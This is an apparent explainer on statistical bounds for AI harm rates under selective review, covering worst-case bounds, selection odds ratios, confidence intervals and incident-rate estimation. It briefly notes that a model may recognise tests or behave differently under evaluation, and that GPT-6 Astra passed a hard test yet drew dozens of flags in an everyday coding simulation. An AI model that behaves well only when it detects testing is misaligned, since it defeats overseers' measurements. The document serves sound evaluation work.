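An analyst who refuses to guess how the chat service picked its 50,000 conversations can still put limits on θ. The harmful share of the unread conversations is unknown, but it must lie between 0 and 100%. Putting those two extremes into the identity θ = r·c + (rate among unseen cases)·(1 − c) gives

r·c ≤ θ ≤ r·c + (1 − c)

The true rate equals the lower limit if every unseen case is harmless, and the upper limit if every one is harmful. These are the worst-case bounds, which *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* describes as the widest range of values consistent with the data.

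For the chat service, r·c is 0.000004 and 1 − c is 0.995, so

0.000004 ≤ θ ≤ 0.995004

The rate is between 4 in a million and 99.5%. In conversations, at least 40 were harmful and at most 9,950,040.

### Why no narrower range is justified

The upper limit minus the lower limit is 1 − c, the unseen share, so the width of the range depends only on coverage. Reading 50,000 of 10 million conversations leaves a range 99.5 percentage points wide, and so does reading 5 million of 1 billion.

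The bounds are also sharp, which means that the data rule out no value between them. Take any value t in the range. It would be the true rate if the rate among unseen cases were

(t − r·c) / (1 − c)

and this is always between 0 and 1. For t = 10%, it is about 10.05%, or 999,960 harmful conversations that nobody read, and the reviewers' files could still be the same. An analyst who reports a range that excludes 10% is therefore relying on an assumption, stated or not.

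When an analyst bounds several rates at once, some combinations of values can be impossible even though each range is sharp by itself. If 30 of the 40 harmful conversations the reviewers found were minor and 10 were severe, the month's severe conversations could number anything from 10 to 9,950,010, and its harmful ones anything from 40 to 9,950,040. But the month can't have had 9,950,010 severe conversations and only 9,950,020 harmful ones, because that would leave only ten minor ones and the reviewers have already found 30.

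### Low coverage still gives a lower limit

Suppose that reviewers read 9.8 million conversations, or 98%, and again find that 0.08% of them are harmful, which makes 7,840. The limits are then

0.0008 × 0.98 ≈ 0.00078

0.00078 + 0.02 ≈ 0.0208

or 0.078% and 2.08%. That is a far better range, but its upper end is still more than 26 times its lower end. The upper limit can never fall below the unseen share, so showing that a harm occurs in fewer than one case in 10,000 means leaving fewer than one in 10,000 unread. At this sample rate, an upper limit of 0.1% would require the reviewers to read all but about 2,000 of the 10 million conversations.

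Failures that someone has found give a usable lower limit at any coverage above zero. If the service's operator had promised at most one harmful conversation in a million, or ten a month, the 40 harmful conversations would disprove the promise no matter how they reached the reviewers. A test suite has zero coverage, so it gives no such limit, and the range for θ stays at 0 to 100%.

The lower limit depends on the 40 conversations really being harmful. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, study what can be inferred from AI judges' labels when the true labels are unknown. Without any restriction on the judges' errors, the labels provide no information about the rate, even if several models judge every case several times. The models might be flagging harmful and harmless cases equally often, and they could still agree with each other, because models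 trained on similar data can share the same mistakes. Assuming that judges flag harmful cases at least as often as harmless ones does not help, because they could still flag both equally often.

Calibration against human labels can supply what is missing. Suppose a judge flags a share f of all the cases it sees. If it catches at least a share a of the harmful cases and correctly passes at least a share b of the harmless ones, then

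(f + b − 1) / b ≤ rate among judged cases ≤ f / a

with 0 and 1 as the outer limits. The chat service's reviewers flagged 0.08% of what they read. If they correctly pass at least 99.99% of harmless conversations, the lower limit is 0.07%, so about 35 of the 40 are real. If the service can vouch only for 99.9%, the lower limit is zero and all 40 could be mistakes.

Checking the flagged cases often works better when harm is rare. The program that judged all 10 million conversations flagged about 53,000 of them, but because its false positive rate was uncertain, the lower limit on the number of harmful conversations was zero. If staff reread a random sample of the flagged conversations and establish that at least 5% of the flags are correct, then at least 2,650 conversations were harmful, however many the program missed.

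### Adding up limits for parts of the traffic

Much more may be known about some kinds of conversation than others. The overall rate is the average of the rates for each kind, weighted by share of traffic, so averaging the upper limits for each kind in the same way gives an upper limit on the overall rate. Any kind that nobody has tested gets a limit of 100%.

| Part of the traffic | Share | Upper limit on its rate | Contribution |
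|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 95% | 0.1% | 0.095% |
| Requests on sensitive topics | 4.9% | 2% | 0.098% |
| Untested | 0.1% | 100% | 0.100% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.293% |

The untested part makes up a thousandth of the traffic but contributes a third of the limit. It also takes the fewest additional tests to improve. A random sample of 149 conversations from this part, with no failures, would lower its limit to 2% and the total to 0.195%. Halving the limit for everyday requests would take about 3,000 more clean tests on top of the 2,995 already run, and would lower the total only to about 0.246%.

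Most of the suites Kaur reviewed could support a limit like the 2%, provided their prompts are a fair sample of that part of the traffic.

If the service could draw at random from its whole log, it wouldn't need the table. A clean random sample of 1,021 conversations would give the same limit of 0.293%, without any need to estimate each part's share of the traffic. Dividing the traffic helps when testers cannot reach some part of it, or when different teams have already tested different parts.

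The shares usually come from the service's own log, where a program assigns each conversation to a topic. The program's mistakes do no harm if the service also uses it to pick the test cases, because "everyday requests" then means the same conversations in the sample and in the share. The mistakes matter if testers wrote prompts about sensitive topics using a broader definition than the program's. Shares also go out of date, for example when a new feature attracts a kind of user who was rare a month earlier, and some traffic may never reach the log.

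An error in the untested share changes the total limit the most, because the service multiplies that share by 100%. If the untested share is really 0.5%, with everyday requests making up 94.6%, the total limit rises from 0.293% to 0.69%. When the service is unsure of the shares, it can set a range for each and report the highest total those ranges allow.

### Samples that contain some of the wrong cases

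The opposite problem is a sample that includes cases from outside the target population. A log might contain conversations by the company's own testers that look like those of ordinary users. Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, show how to bound the true rate if the analyst can put an upper limit ε on the share of stray cases in the sample.

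Suppose that reviewers read 1,000 conversations and 30 are harmful, and that at most 20 of the 1,000 came from testers. Nobody knows which ones. If all 20 were harmful, real users had 10 harmful conversations out of 980, or 1.02%. If none were, real users had 30 out of 980, or 3.06%. For a sample rate r, the general formula is

(r − ε) / (1 − ε) ≤ true rate ≤ r / (1 − ε)

with 0 and 1 again as the outer limits. This is the contaminated-sampling case, in which the strays tell us nothing about real users but the remaining 980 conversations still represent them fairly.

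In the corrupted-sampling case, the testers' conversations have replaced 20 real ones, perhaps because of a fault in the log, and the lost conversations may have been unusual. The analyst doesn't know how many of the testers' 20 conversations were harmful, or how many of the 20 lost ones were. If all the testers' conversations were harmful and all the lost ones harmless, 10 of the 1,000 real conversations were harmful. If the reverse is true, 50 were. The rate therefore lies between r − ε and r + ε, or 1% and 5%.

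Horowitz and Manski apply both formulas to US household incomes in 1989. The Census Bureau reported that 51.5% of households had incomes below $30,000, but it had estimated missing answers for up to 12.1% of households. The share below $30,000 was therefore between 44.8% and 58.6% among households that answered in full, and between 39.4% and 63.6% among all households. The second range is 24.2 percentage points wide, twice the maximum share of estimated incomes, because the published totals didn't show which incomes were estimates. If the bureau had marked them, an analyst could have calculated the share among full answers exactly, and the range for all households would have been half as wide.

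When a harm is rare, even a small share of strays can bring the lower limit to zero, which happens once ε equals the sample rate. At the chat service's sample rate of 0.08%, 40 stray conversations among the 50,000 could account for every harmful one. Horowitz and Manski quote a statistics textbook's view that gross errors of 1–10% are the rule in routine data. At that level, no one can prove from an unchecked log that a harm with a measured rate of 0.08% happens at all. The upper limit is less affected. With ε at 1%, it is 0.081% under contaminated sampling and 1.08% under corrupted sampling.

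Horowitz and Manski argue that without a limit ε on the share of errors, nobody can say how far the sample rate might be from the truth. An analyst who avoids choosing ε by reporting only the sample rate therefore leaves the possible error in place but unreported.

### Confidence intervals for a range

The chat service's 40 harmful conversations are an exact count for a completed month, so its worst-case bounds have no chance error. Bounds have chance error when their limits are estimated from a random sample.

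Suppose the service draws 1,000 conversations at random, but users have already deleted 100 of them. Reviewers read the other 900 and find 18 harmful. Users might be more or less likely to delete harmful conversations than others, so the service assumes nothing about the missing 100. The estimated limits on the harmful share are 18/1,000, or 1.8%, if none of the missing conversations were harmful, and 118/1,000, or 11.8%, if all of them were. Both estimates would vary with the sample drawn.

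A confidence interval has to extend beyond the limits to allow for this. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, point out that the interval can be designed to have a 95% chance of containing either the whole range of possible rates or the one true rate. Containing the whole range is harder, because the interval fails if either end of the range falls outside it.

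The service extends each end of the range by 1.96 standard errors to contain the whole range, which gives an interval from 1.0% to 13.8%. To contain the true rate, 1.645 standard errors are enough, which gives an interval from 1.1% to 13.5%. The smaller number is enough because the two ends of the range are ten percentage points apart. If the true rate is close to 11.8%, the interval's lower end will almost certainly be below it, so the interval can miss only at the upper end, and the entire 5% chance of error can go there. The reverse holds if the true rate is close to 1.8%. Since nobody knows which end the true rate is near, the service extends both by 1.645 standard errors.

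This reasoning fails when very few outcomes are missing. The two ends of the range are then so close together that the interval can miss the true rate on either side, and the chance that it contains the true rate drops towards 90%. The interval would also be shorter with one conversation missing than with none, which is absurd. Imbens and Manski instead choose a number between 1.645 and 1.96, depending on how wide the range is compared with its standard error. If only one of the 1,000 conversations were missing and 20 of the others were harmful, the number would be about 1.86.

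Someone deciding whether to release a system usually cares about the true rate, so they would naturally use the shorter interval. An interval for the whole range better describes what the data can establish. If only the upper limit matters, both approaches use 1.645 standard errors, so there is no need to choose between them.

These intervals use a normal approximation, which is poor when there are very few failures. An exact alternative is to count every missing case as a failure and calculate an ordinary upper confidence limit, as for a fair sample. If reviewers had found nothing harmful in the 900 conversations, the service would count the 100 deleted ones as failures, and the 95% upper limit would be 11.7%. Ignoring the deleted conversations would have given a limit of 0.33%.

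### Using several limits together

The total of 0.293% for the divided traffic combines two 95% confidence limits, one for everyday requests and one for sensitive topics. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be nearly 10%. To be 95% confident that both hold, the service can use a 97.5% limit for each. With the same clean tests, the limits become 0.123% and 2.45%, and the total rises to 0.337%. With ten tested parts, each would need a 99.5% limit, and it takes about 77% more clean tests to establish the same maximum rate at 99.5% confidence as at 95%. This method is cautious because the total can still be correct when one part exceeds its limit and another is well below.

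A developer who recalculates a single limit as tests accumulate, and stops when it looks low enough, also gives a bad system extra chances to pass. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derive a limit that remains valid however often the developer checks it and whenever testing stops. It bounds the chance that the next case will show a new kind of failure, which is useful to a developer who fixes each kind as it appears.

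The Good–Turing method estimates that chance by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of cases. On records of real coding agents, Li and colleagues' limit was lower than one based on Good–Turing, even though the Good–Turing limit was valid for only one look at the data. Li and colleagues' method requires random draws from actual use, or tests that differ from actual use in a known way. It can't replace the 100% in the table because nobody has drawn any cases from that part of the traffic.

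### The objection that the bounds are too wide

A range from 4 in a million to 99.5% is too wide to help anyone decide whether to keep the chat service running. Cochran gave up such bounds for surveys for the same reason.

Worst-case bounds are even less informative for comparisons. Suppose an undocumented process sends half of the month's conversations to a new model, and reviewers read all 10 million. They find harm in 0.05% of the new model's conversations and 0.1% of the old model's. The service wants to know how the harm rate would change if it went from using only the old model to using only the new one. But nobody can observe what the new model would have done with the old model's 5 million conversations, or the reverse, so the bounds on the change run from about −50 to +50 percentage points. *A First Course in Causal Inference* describes such bounds as often uninteresting in practice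 because they often include zero. For a yes-or-no outcome they always include zero, so they can never show whether the new model is safer.

*Instrumental Variables* (2014) is a more sympathetic critique. It calls Manski's approach "principled and coherent" but objects to reporting only the bounds, because two datasets can produce the same bounds and still differ in what they reveal. Suppose two chat services each read 50,000 of their 10 million conversations and find 40 harmful ones. The first service read all 10,000 of its conversations about medicines and found all 40 there, so it knows that exactly 0.4% of those conversations were harmful. The second read only some of its conversations on each topic, so it doesn't know the exact rate for any topic. The bounds on the overall rate are the same for both services, but the first should also report its 0.4%.

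Manski replies that the width of the bounds shows what the data cannot settle. He adds that people who disagree about the assumptions can still agree on the bounds. A developer and a critic who disagree about how the 50,000 conversations reached the reviewers must both accept that at least 40 were harmful, and that their dispute is about the other 9.95 million. Manski also criticizes researchers who switch to a question that the data can answer exactly. The service would do this if it presented 0.08% as its safety record, since that figure is exact only for the conversations that reviewers received.

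Cochran was right that these bounds are of little use when coverage is low. Reading 50,000 conversations narrowed the initial range of 0 to 100% by only half a percentage point. That width still doesn't justify reporting an unsupported 0.08% instead. The method can also give narrower ranges. Its upper limit was 2.08% with 98% coverage and 0.293% with the traffic divided into parts.

Manski's answer is convincing as a rule for honest reporting, but a service that has to act needs more. Nobody who runs the service believes that 9.95 million conversations were harmful, and the worst-case bounds leave out their reasons, such as the number of returning customers. If the service can defend the claim that unread conversations are at most ten times as likely to be harmful as read ones, its upper limit falls from 99.5% to about 0.8%. A critic who doubts the factor of ten can substitute another.

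## Narrowing the bounds with assumptions about selection

To get a narrower range than 4 in a million to 99.5%, the chat service has to assume something about how conversations reach its reviewers. The mildest useful assumption concerns only the direction of selection. If reviewed conversations are harmful at least as often as unread ones, which is the assumption of monotone selection, the rate among unread conversations is at most r. The overall rate is then at most r as well:

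r·c ≤ θ ≤ r

For the chat service, this gives a range of 0.0004% to 0.08%, or 40 to 8,000 harmful conversations. The upper limit is more than a thousand times lower than before. For a test suite, where coverage is zero, the range is zero to r.

### Checking the assumption against red-team results

Because red-teamers look for failures, their failure rate is often a valid upper limit on the rate in ordinary use, but too high to be useful. On Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts, the older open model gave harmful answers 31% of the time with no attack technique added. Few people would have guessed that the rate in its ordinary conversations was higher than that.

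The assumption can also fail. GPT-6 Astra's rate on OpenAI's hard test was 0%. If that were an upper limit on all its serious misbehaviour, the simulation of everyday coding work should have produced no flags, but it produced dozens. The two tests did not look for exactly the same misbehaviour, so this result doesn't conclusively refute the assumption.

Monotone selection is least credible when a model has learned to refuse the test prompts or can recognise a test. It is also doubtful if the target population consists of determined attackers, who may search harder than the red team did. For the chat service, complaints and filters support the assumption, but users who evade the filters count against it.

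### Infection rates from selective testing

Epidemiologists had the same problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Few people had taken a test, and most of those had symptoms or had been in contact with an infected person. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) assumed that untested people were infected no more often than tested people. Without such an assumption, their range for the infection rate in Illinois, where 0.5% of people had been tested, would have been more than 99.5 percentage points wide.

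The table gives their results for 6 April 2020 and the ranges for 24 April that Manski (2020) reports in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*. The infection rates are cumulative.

| Place | Share tested by 6 April | Positive share of tests | Infection rate, 6 April | Infection rate, 24 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 0.5% | 19.5% | 0.1% to 51.7% | 0.4% to 52.5% |
| New York | 1.7% | 40.8% | 0.8% to 64.5% | 1.7% to 61.8% |
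| Italy | 1.2% | 18.4% | 0.3% to 51.0% | 0.6% to 47.1% |

If the tests had been perfect, the upper limit for Illinois would have been 19.5%. It is much higher because Manski and Molinari also assumed that between 10% and 40% of people who tested negative were really infected. The upper limit on the rate among tested people, and therefore among everyone, is

0.195 + 0.4 × 0.805 ≈ 0.517

Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, objects to this second assumption. If up to 40% of negative results may be wrong, the upper limit can never fall below 40%, even if every test comes back negative. Stoye instead assumes that the tests detect between 70% and 95% of infections, a range supported by the medical literature of the time. Under monotone selection, the upper limit is the positive share divided by 0.7. For Illinois, this gives about 28%,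 roughly half of Manski and Molinari's limit.

The difference affected a public argument about how deadly the virus was. Some commentators suggested that the share of infected people who die was no higher than for influenza. An upper limit on infections gives a lower limit on that share, and by mid-April Stoye's lower limit for Italy was well above the share for influenza.

The chat service has to make a similar choice if its reviewers sometimes miss harm. If it assumes that they catch at least 70% of the harmful conversations they read and never flag a harmless one, the upper limit under monotone selection rises from 0.08% to 0.11%. If it assumes instead that up to 1% of the conversations they passed as harmless were harmful, the limit rises to 1.08%. When a harm is rare, even a small allowance for missed cases can be larger than the rate the reviewers found.

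### The selection odds ratio

Monotone selection ignores any information about how strong the selection is. To use such information, let a be the chance that a harmful conversation enters the sample and b the chance that a harmless one does. The selection odds ratio, λ, is a/b. Out of N conversations, Nθ are harmful and N(1 − θ) are harmless, so on average the sample contains Nθa harmful and N(1 − θ)b harmless ones. Dividing the first number by the second gives

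r / (1 − r) = (a/b) × θ / (1 − θ)

The odds of an event with probability x are x/(1 − x), so this is the same as

odds(r) = λ · odds(θ)

Selection multiplies the odds of harm by λ. Solving for the true rate gives

θ = r / (λ + (1 − λ)r)

A higher λ means a lower θ, because more of the harm in the sample is due to selection. If λ lies between a lower limit L and an upper limit U, then

r / (U + (1 − U)r) ≤ θ ≤ r / (L + (1 − L)r)

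Suppose the chat service believes that complaints and filters make a harmful conversation at most 20 times as likely to be reviewed as a harmless one, and that evasion makes it at worst half as likely. With λ between 0.5 and 20, the limits are

0.0008 / (20 − 19 × 0.0008) ≈ 0.00004

0.0008 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.0008) ≈ 0.0016

or about 0.004% to 0.16%, which is between 400 and 16,000 harmful conversations. When harm is rare, θ is close to r/λ, so an analyst can find these limits by dividing 0.08% by 20 and by 0.5.

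Monotone selection means that λ is at least 1. For this service, λ can't exceed about 200, because at that value the reviewers would already have read every harmful conversation.

Stoye uses a slightly different ratio, κ, which compares the odds of being tested rather than the probabilities. κ and λ are nearly equal when coverage is low. If the service set κ rather than λ at 20, the lower limit would be 0.0044% instead of 0.0040%. *How many people are infected?* (2020), a study of COVID-19 in Austria, calls limiting this odds ratio a "potentially more satisfying" way to model selection than the one it uses.

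### Break-even values

Two people who disagree about λ can still agree on how large or small it would have to be to overturn a conclusion. This break-even value comes from putting the claimed limit on the rate, θ*, into the formula:

λ* = odds(r) / odds(θ*)

For the claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations are harmful, it is

(0.0008 / 0.9992) / (0.001 / 0.999) ≈ 0.80

The claim fails if λ is below 0.80. For example, with a sample rate of 0.08%, the true rate would be above 0.1% if harmful conversations were only three quarters as likely as harmless ones to reach the reviewers.

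| Claim about θ | Break-even λ | What has to be true of a harmful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 0.08 | More than 8% as likely to be reviewed as a harmless one |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 0.80 | More than 80% as likely |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 8.0 | More than 8 times as likely |

The first claim is fairly safe, because it would be false only if selection disfavoured harmful conversations by a factor of more than 12. The last claim requires selection to have strongly favoured such conversations, which the service would have to demonstrate.

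These values assume that 0.08% is exact. If the selection process could easily have picked a different 50,000 conversations, the service should use the 95% upper limit on r, about 0.104%. This raises the break-even value for the middle claim to 1.04, so even a perfectly fair sample of this size would not quite support the claim.

### When the sample contains no failures

If r is zero, the formula gives a true rate of zero for every value of λ above zero. An analyst who gets the same answer with λ at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 therefore can't conclude that selection doesn't matter.

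The remedy is to replace r with its upper confidence limit. For 520 clean cases, that limit is 0.57%. If failing cases were at worst a tenth as likely to enter the suite as others, the limit on θ is

0.0057 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0057) ≈ 0.055

or about 5.5%. The 95% confidence carries over, because a higher r always means a higher θ, but it now depends on λ really being at least 0.1. With a lower limit of 0.01 for λ, the upper limit on θ would be 37%.

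Selection against failures also increases the number of clean cases needed to rule out a given failure rate. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 clean cases from a fair sample, but 2,968 if λ may be as low as 0.1.

No number of tests is enough if λ could be zero, which would mean that failing cases never enter the suite. The model in the earlier example, which fails only in very long conversations, had a failure rate of 0.01% in the testers' pool and 90% in use, so λ was close to zero, at about 1 in 90,000.

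### Limiting each case's chance of selection

The formula works for yes-or-no outcomes. For outcomes measured on a scale, such as incident severity, Aronow and Lee (2013) give a related method in *Interval estimation of population means under unknown but bounded probabilities*. The analyst has to state a limit, γ, on how many times more likely one case can be to enter the sample than another. Aronow and Lee applied the method to used needles collected by a syringe programme in New Haven, Connecticut.

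Suppose reviewers score six incidents for severity at 0, 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, an average of 2.5, and that γ is 3. A case with a third of another's chance of selection stands for three times as many cases in the population. So the true average is a weighted average of the six scores, in which no weight is more than three times any other. To find the highest average that these weights allow:

1. Sort the scores.
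2. Give the highest score a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1, and calculate the average.
3. Extend the triple weight to the second-highest score, then the third, and so on, calculating the average each time.
4. Take the largest result.

| Scores with triple weight | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31/8 ≈ 3.88 |
| 8 and 4 | 39/10 = 3.90 |
| 8, 4 and 2 | 43/12 ≈ 3.58 |
| 8, 4, 2 and 1 | 45/14 ≈ 3.21 |

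The upper limit is 3.90. No other permitted set of weights gives a higher value, because every score above 3.90 already has the largest weight and every score below it has the smallest. Starting from the lowest scores instead puts triple weight on the two zeros and the 1, which gives a lower limit of 17/12, or about 1.42.

If the reviewers had recorded only whether each incident was severe, and one of the six was, the same steps would give a range from 1/16 to 3/8. The odds formula gives the same range when λ lies between 1/3 and 3. The zero-failure trap affects this method too, because if none of the six incidents were severe, the estimated rate would be zero under any set of weights.

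Tudball, Hughes and colleagues (2019) list other drawbacks of Aronow and Lee's method in *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias*. The method has no procedure for handling chance error, and its ranges are often implausibly wide for reasonable values of γ. Later work tries to narrow the ranges by using what the analyst knows about the population.

### Adding knowledge about the population

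Assumptions about the shape of the distribution can narrow the bounds. The weights that produce Aronow and Lee's limits jump at some score, which implies that the population distribution changes abruptly there. Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta (2017), in *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean under unknown probabilities*, exclude weights that imply an implausible shape. They wanted to know the average mathematics score that Aymara students in Chile would have achieved if all of them had taken the university admission test. The 847 who took it in 2008 averaged 502. With γ at 9, the range without shape constraints is 410 to 591.

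Assuming that the whole population's scores are symmetric narrows the range to between 426 and 578. A weaker assumption, log-concavity, requires a single peak and tails that thin out quickly. It gives 414 to 589, which barely narrows the original range. Miratrix and colleagues note that plausible shape constraints are less common for yes-or-no outcomes, so their method offers little help with θ. It could also give misleading results for the severity of AI incidents, because severity is unlikely to be symmetric and assuming thin tails would exclude the rare catastrophes that a safety analyst most needs to consider.

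Known facts about the population are more promising for narrowing the bounds. Tudball and colleagues use a survey's response rate, the population averages of recorded traits, and whether a trait makes selection more or less likely. They also provide confidence intervals. Their motivating example is UK Biobank, a large health study whose volunteers differ from the rest of the country in education and health.

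Suppose the chat service's reviewers read 1,000 conversations and find harm in 20 of the 200 about medicines and 8 of the 800 on other topics. With γ at 3, the range for the overall rate is 0.95% to 7.95%. If the service's log shows that 10% of all its conversations are about medicines, half their share of the sample, the weights must reproduce that 10%. The service then can't give triple weight to all 28 harmful conversations and the minimum weight to everything else, so the range narrows to between 1.06% and 3.5%.

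A population fact can also show that the assumed limit is too low. If 40% of the reviewed conversations were about medicines, but only 10% of all conversations were, then conversations about medicines were on average six times as likely to be reviewed as the rest. No set of weights with γ = 3 could fit the log, so the service would have to raise γ.

In *Statistical Inference Under Constrained Selection Bias*, Cortes-Gomez, Dulce and colleagues (2023) find the highest and lowest results consistent with known population averages. They don't use γ because, they argue, nobody can check a limit on the strength of selection without data from the target population. In experiments with simulated and census data, where they knew the true value, their ranges always contained it. The ranges narrowed as they added facts, and were often almost a single value when they also knew which traits had driven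 selection.

This approach requires facts related to the outcome. Without γ, the share of conversations about medicines would be useless, because the few harmful conversations in each topic could represent nearly all of that topic's traffic. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are uninformative if the known facts are unrelated to the other variables. In their study of more than five million medical claims from COVID-19 patients, the outcome of interest was hospitalization, and they had official hospitalization totals for each racial group. Few AI developers have an equivalent total for harm. Like weighting, the method also requires every kind of case to have some chance of entering the sample.

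### Where limits on λ can come from

The best source is a record of how selection worked. In the earlier version of the example, the service knew its filter's selection probabilities, and weighting gave an estimate of 2,150 harmful conversations. That estimate corresponds to a λ of about 3.7, well inside the range from 0.5 to 20.

Another source is a random sample from a similar population. Indiana tested a random sample of its residents for COVID-19 in late April 2020, and *Addressing selection bias and measurement error in COVID-19 case count data* (2020) uses the results to help correct the state's ordinary case counts. The chat service could similarly check a random sample of conversations in one month and apply the resulting λ to later months. If a random sample of 50,000 conversations contained 20 harmful ones and the usual process found 40 in the same number, λ would be about 2, with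 a 95% interval from roughly 1.2 to 3.4.

This works only if selection stays the same. A new filter or a change in how users complain could move λ outside that interval. Random samples are also rarely complete. Indiana contacted 15,495 people and tested 3,658 of them, and those who agreed to take part may have differed from the rest.

Without such data, the limits on λ have to come from judgement, and people can choose them to suit a conclusion. A developer who wants to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) can assume that λ is at least 0.85, which gives an upper limit of 0.094%, while a critic can assume 0.5, which gives 0.16%. Both assumptions seem moderate. The developer's choice would be more credible if the developer had recorded it, with reasons, before seeing the sample rate. Publishing the break-even value of λ also helps, because readers can compare it with their own view.

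A narrow range may simply reflect a strong assumption. *Estimating population infection rates from non-random testing data* reports much narrower ranges for COVID-19 than Manski and Molinari do because it assumes more about how people were selected for testing. It warns policymakers that the ranges would be wider if they allowed for doubt about the model. Manski and Molinari report only their wide ranges because they saw no credible basis for stronger assumptions, and they invite readers who can justify such assumptions to work out the consequences.

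### Comparing two models on the same suite

Evaluators often run the same suite on two models in the hope that its bias will affect both equally. Applying the odds formula to models A and B and dividing one result by the other gives

odds(r_A) / odds(r_B) = (λ_A / λ_B) × odds(θ_A) / odds(θ_B)

The bias cancels only if λ is the same for both models. Using the same prompts doesn't ensure this, because λ depends on which cases each model fails, and those can differ between models.

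Suppose model A fails on 10% of hostile requests and 0.01% of ordinary ones, while model B fails on 5% and 0.1%. A suite made up of hostile requests shows B failing half as often as A. If only one request in 1,000 is hostile in actual use, the true rates are

A: 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0002

B: 0.001 × 0.05 + 0.999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00105

so B causes harm about five times as often. The suite exaggerates A's odds of failure by a factor of about 556 and B's by a factor of about 50.

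OpenAI's hard test and AISI's supply-chain simulation ranked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders, which suggests that this happens in practice. At least one of those rankings is wrong about which model misbehaves less overall.

Break-even analysis also works for comparisons. In the invented example, A's odds of failure on the suite are 2.1 times B's, so the ranking reverses if λ_A is more than 2.1 times λ_B. If an analyst can say only that both values lie between L and U, they can conclude from the suite that B is safer only when A's odds are more than U/L times B's. With limits of 0.5 and 20, that threshold is 40.

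Even if λ is equal for both models, only the ratio of their odds is unbiased. If λ is 100, suite rates of 10% and 5% correspond to true rates of about 0.11% and 0.05%. Choosing the second model would prevent about six harmful outcomes per 10,000 uses, compared with 500 if the suite rates were the true rates.

### Partial identification in recent AI research

Some AI papers from 2026 use or recommend partial identification, but for different purposes. In *AccretionLink*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) use the odds formula with λ between L and U. They study a ranking service that chooses which of a person's genuine posts a profiling program sees. They bound the share of all the person's posts that contain a particular cue, which might hint at a private trait. If half of the selected posts contain the cue and λ is between 1/4 and 4, the true share is between 20% and 80%. The mathematics would be the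 same for harmful conversations, but Alpay and Alpay do not apply it to an AI model's failure rate.

Their continuous monitoring system raises an alarm when cues appear more often than the stated limits allow. They also show that if U is set too low, the guaranteed maximum chance of a false alarm can grow exponentially with the number of posts. For example, if each post multiplied that maximum by 1.05, it would rise from 5% to 57% after 50 posts.

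*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies worst-case bounds to harm by AI agents. It uses an agent's existing logs to bound the harm rate under a proposed change, such as a safety gate that refuses risky actions and lets the agent try again. For runs in which the gate would have changed nothing, the log shows whether harm would have occurred. In the remaining runs the agent would have continued after a refusal, and no log shows what it would have done. If the gate would have changed nothing in 900 of 1,000 runs, and nine of those 900 were harmful, the harm rate with the gate is between 0.9% (if none of the other 100 runs would have been harmful) and 10.9% (if all of them would have been).

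In their experiment, a log of 7,200 runs was not enough to decide whether to approve either of two such gates. Rerunning only the affected runs from saved states was enough to decide both, with half as many agent calls as a live test would have needed. These bounds deal with missing outcomes in recorded runs. They assume that, apart from the change, the logged runs represent future use, and they include no limit on λ to allow for biased selection of runs.

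In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) calculate expected loss by multiplying the chance of a failure, the chance that the failure leads to harm, and the severity of the harm. They list Manski's bounds among the methods that could help test this framework on incident databases, but their case study of a trading program that lost Knight Capital $440 million in 2012 uses single estimates instead of ranges.

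## From incident counts to bounds on an incident rate

The selection odds ratio is no help with an incident record, because harmless uses have no chance of entering it. An analyst who wants a rate needs two numbers from elsewhere, the exposure E and the reporting probability π. If incidents occur at a rate of θ per use, there are θ·E of them, and on average θ·E·π reach the record. Solving for the rate gives

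θ = count / (π·E)

Suppose that a record contains 40 incidents involving one product in one year. The product had between 1 and 2 billion uses, and between 2% and 50% of its incidents reached the record. The rate is lowest if π and E are both at the top of their ranges:

40 / (0.5 × 2 billion) = 4 in 100 million

and highest if both are at the bottom:

40 / (0.02 × 1 billion) = 2 in a million

The highest possible rate is 50 times the lowest. Uncertainty about π contributes a factor of 25 and uncertainty about E only a factor of 2, so better usage figures would do little to narrow the range. Chance variation in the count matters even less, since the 95% upper limit on a count of 40 is about 52, which raises the highest rate from 2 to 2.6 in a million.

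We can't put a useful upper limit on the rate without a lower limit on π. The rate could be 4% if π is one in a million, and close to 100% if π is even smaller. The lower limit on the rate is more reliable because π can't exceed 1. Even if every incident was reported, 40 genuine incidents in at most 2 billion uses mean a rate of at least 2 in 100 million.

Treating different kinds of incident separately often helps, because π is an average over all of them. Suppose 30 of the 40 recorded incidents were severe injuries and 10 were minor errors. If at least half of all severe injuries are recorded, and between 0.1% and 5% of minor errors are, then there were 30 to 60 severe injuries and 200 to 10,000 minor errors. The number of severe injuries is therefore known to within a factor of two, even though the total is very uncertain.

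If the record is empty, the analyst can put 3 in place of the count, as in the rule of three. With at least 1 billion uses and a π of at least 2%, the 95% upper limit is

3 / (0.02 × 1 billion) = 15 in 100 million

If π could be as low as one in 100,000, the limit would be 3 in 10,000, which is 2,000 times higher. An empty record is therefore reassuring only about kinds of harm that would probably have been recorded if they had occurred.

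### The missing denominator

The analyst in this example knew the exposure to within a factor of two, but for most AI systems, outsiders know much less. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls this gap the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. If reported harms double in a year, we can't tell from the count alone whether systems are failing more often, people are detecting or reporting more of the failures, or deployment has doubled.

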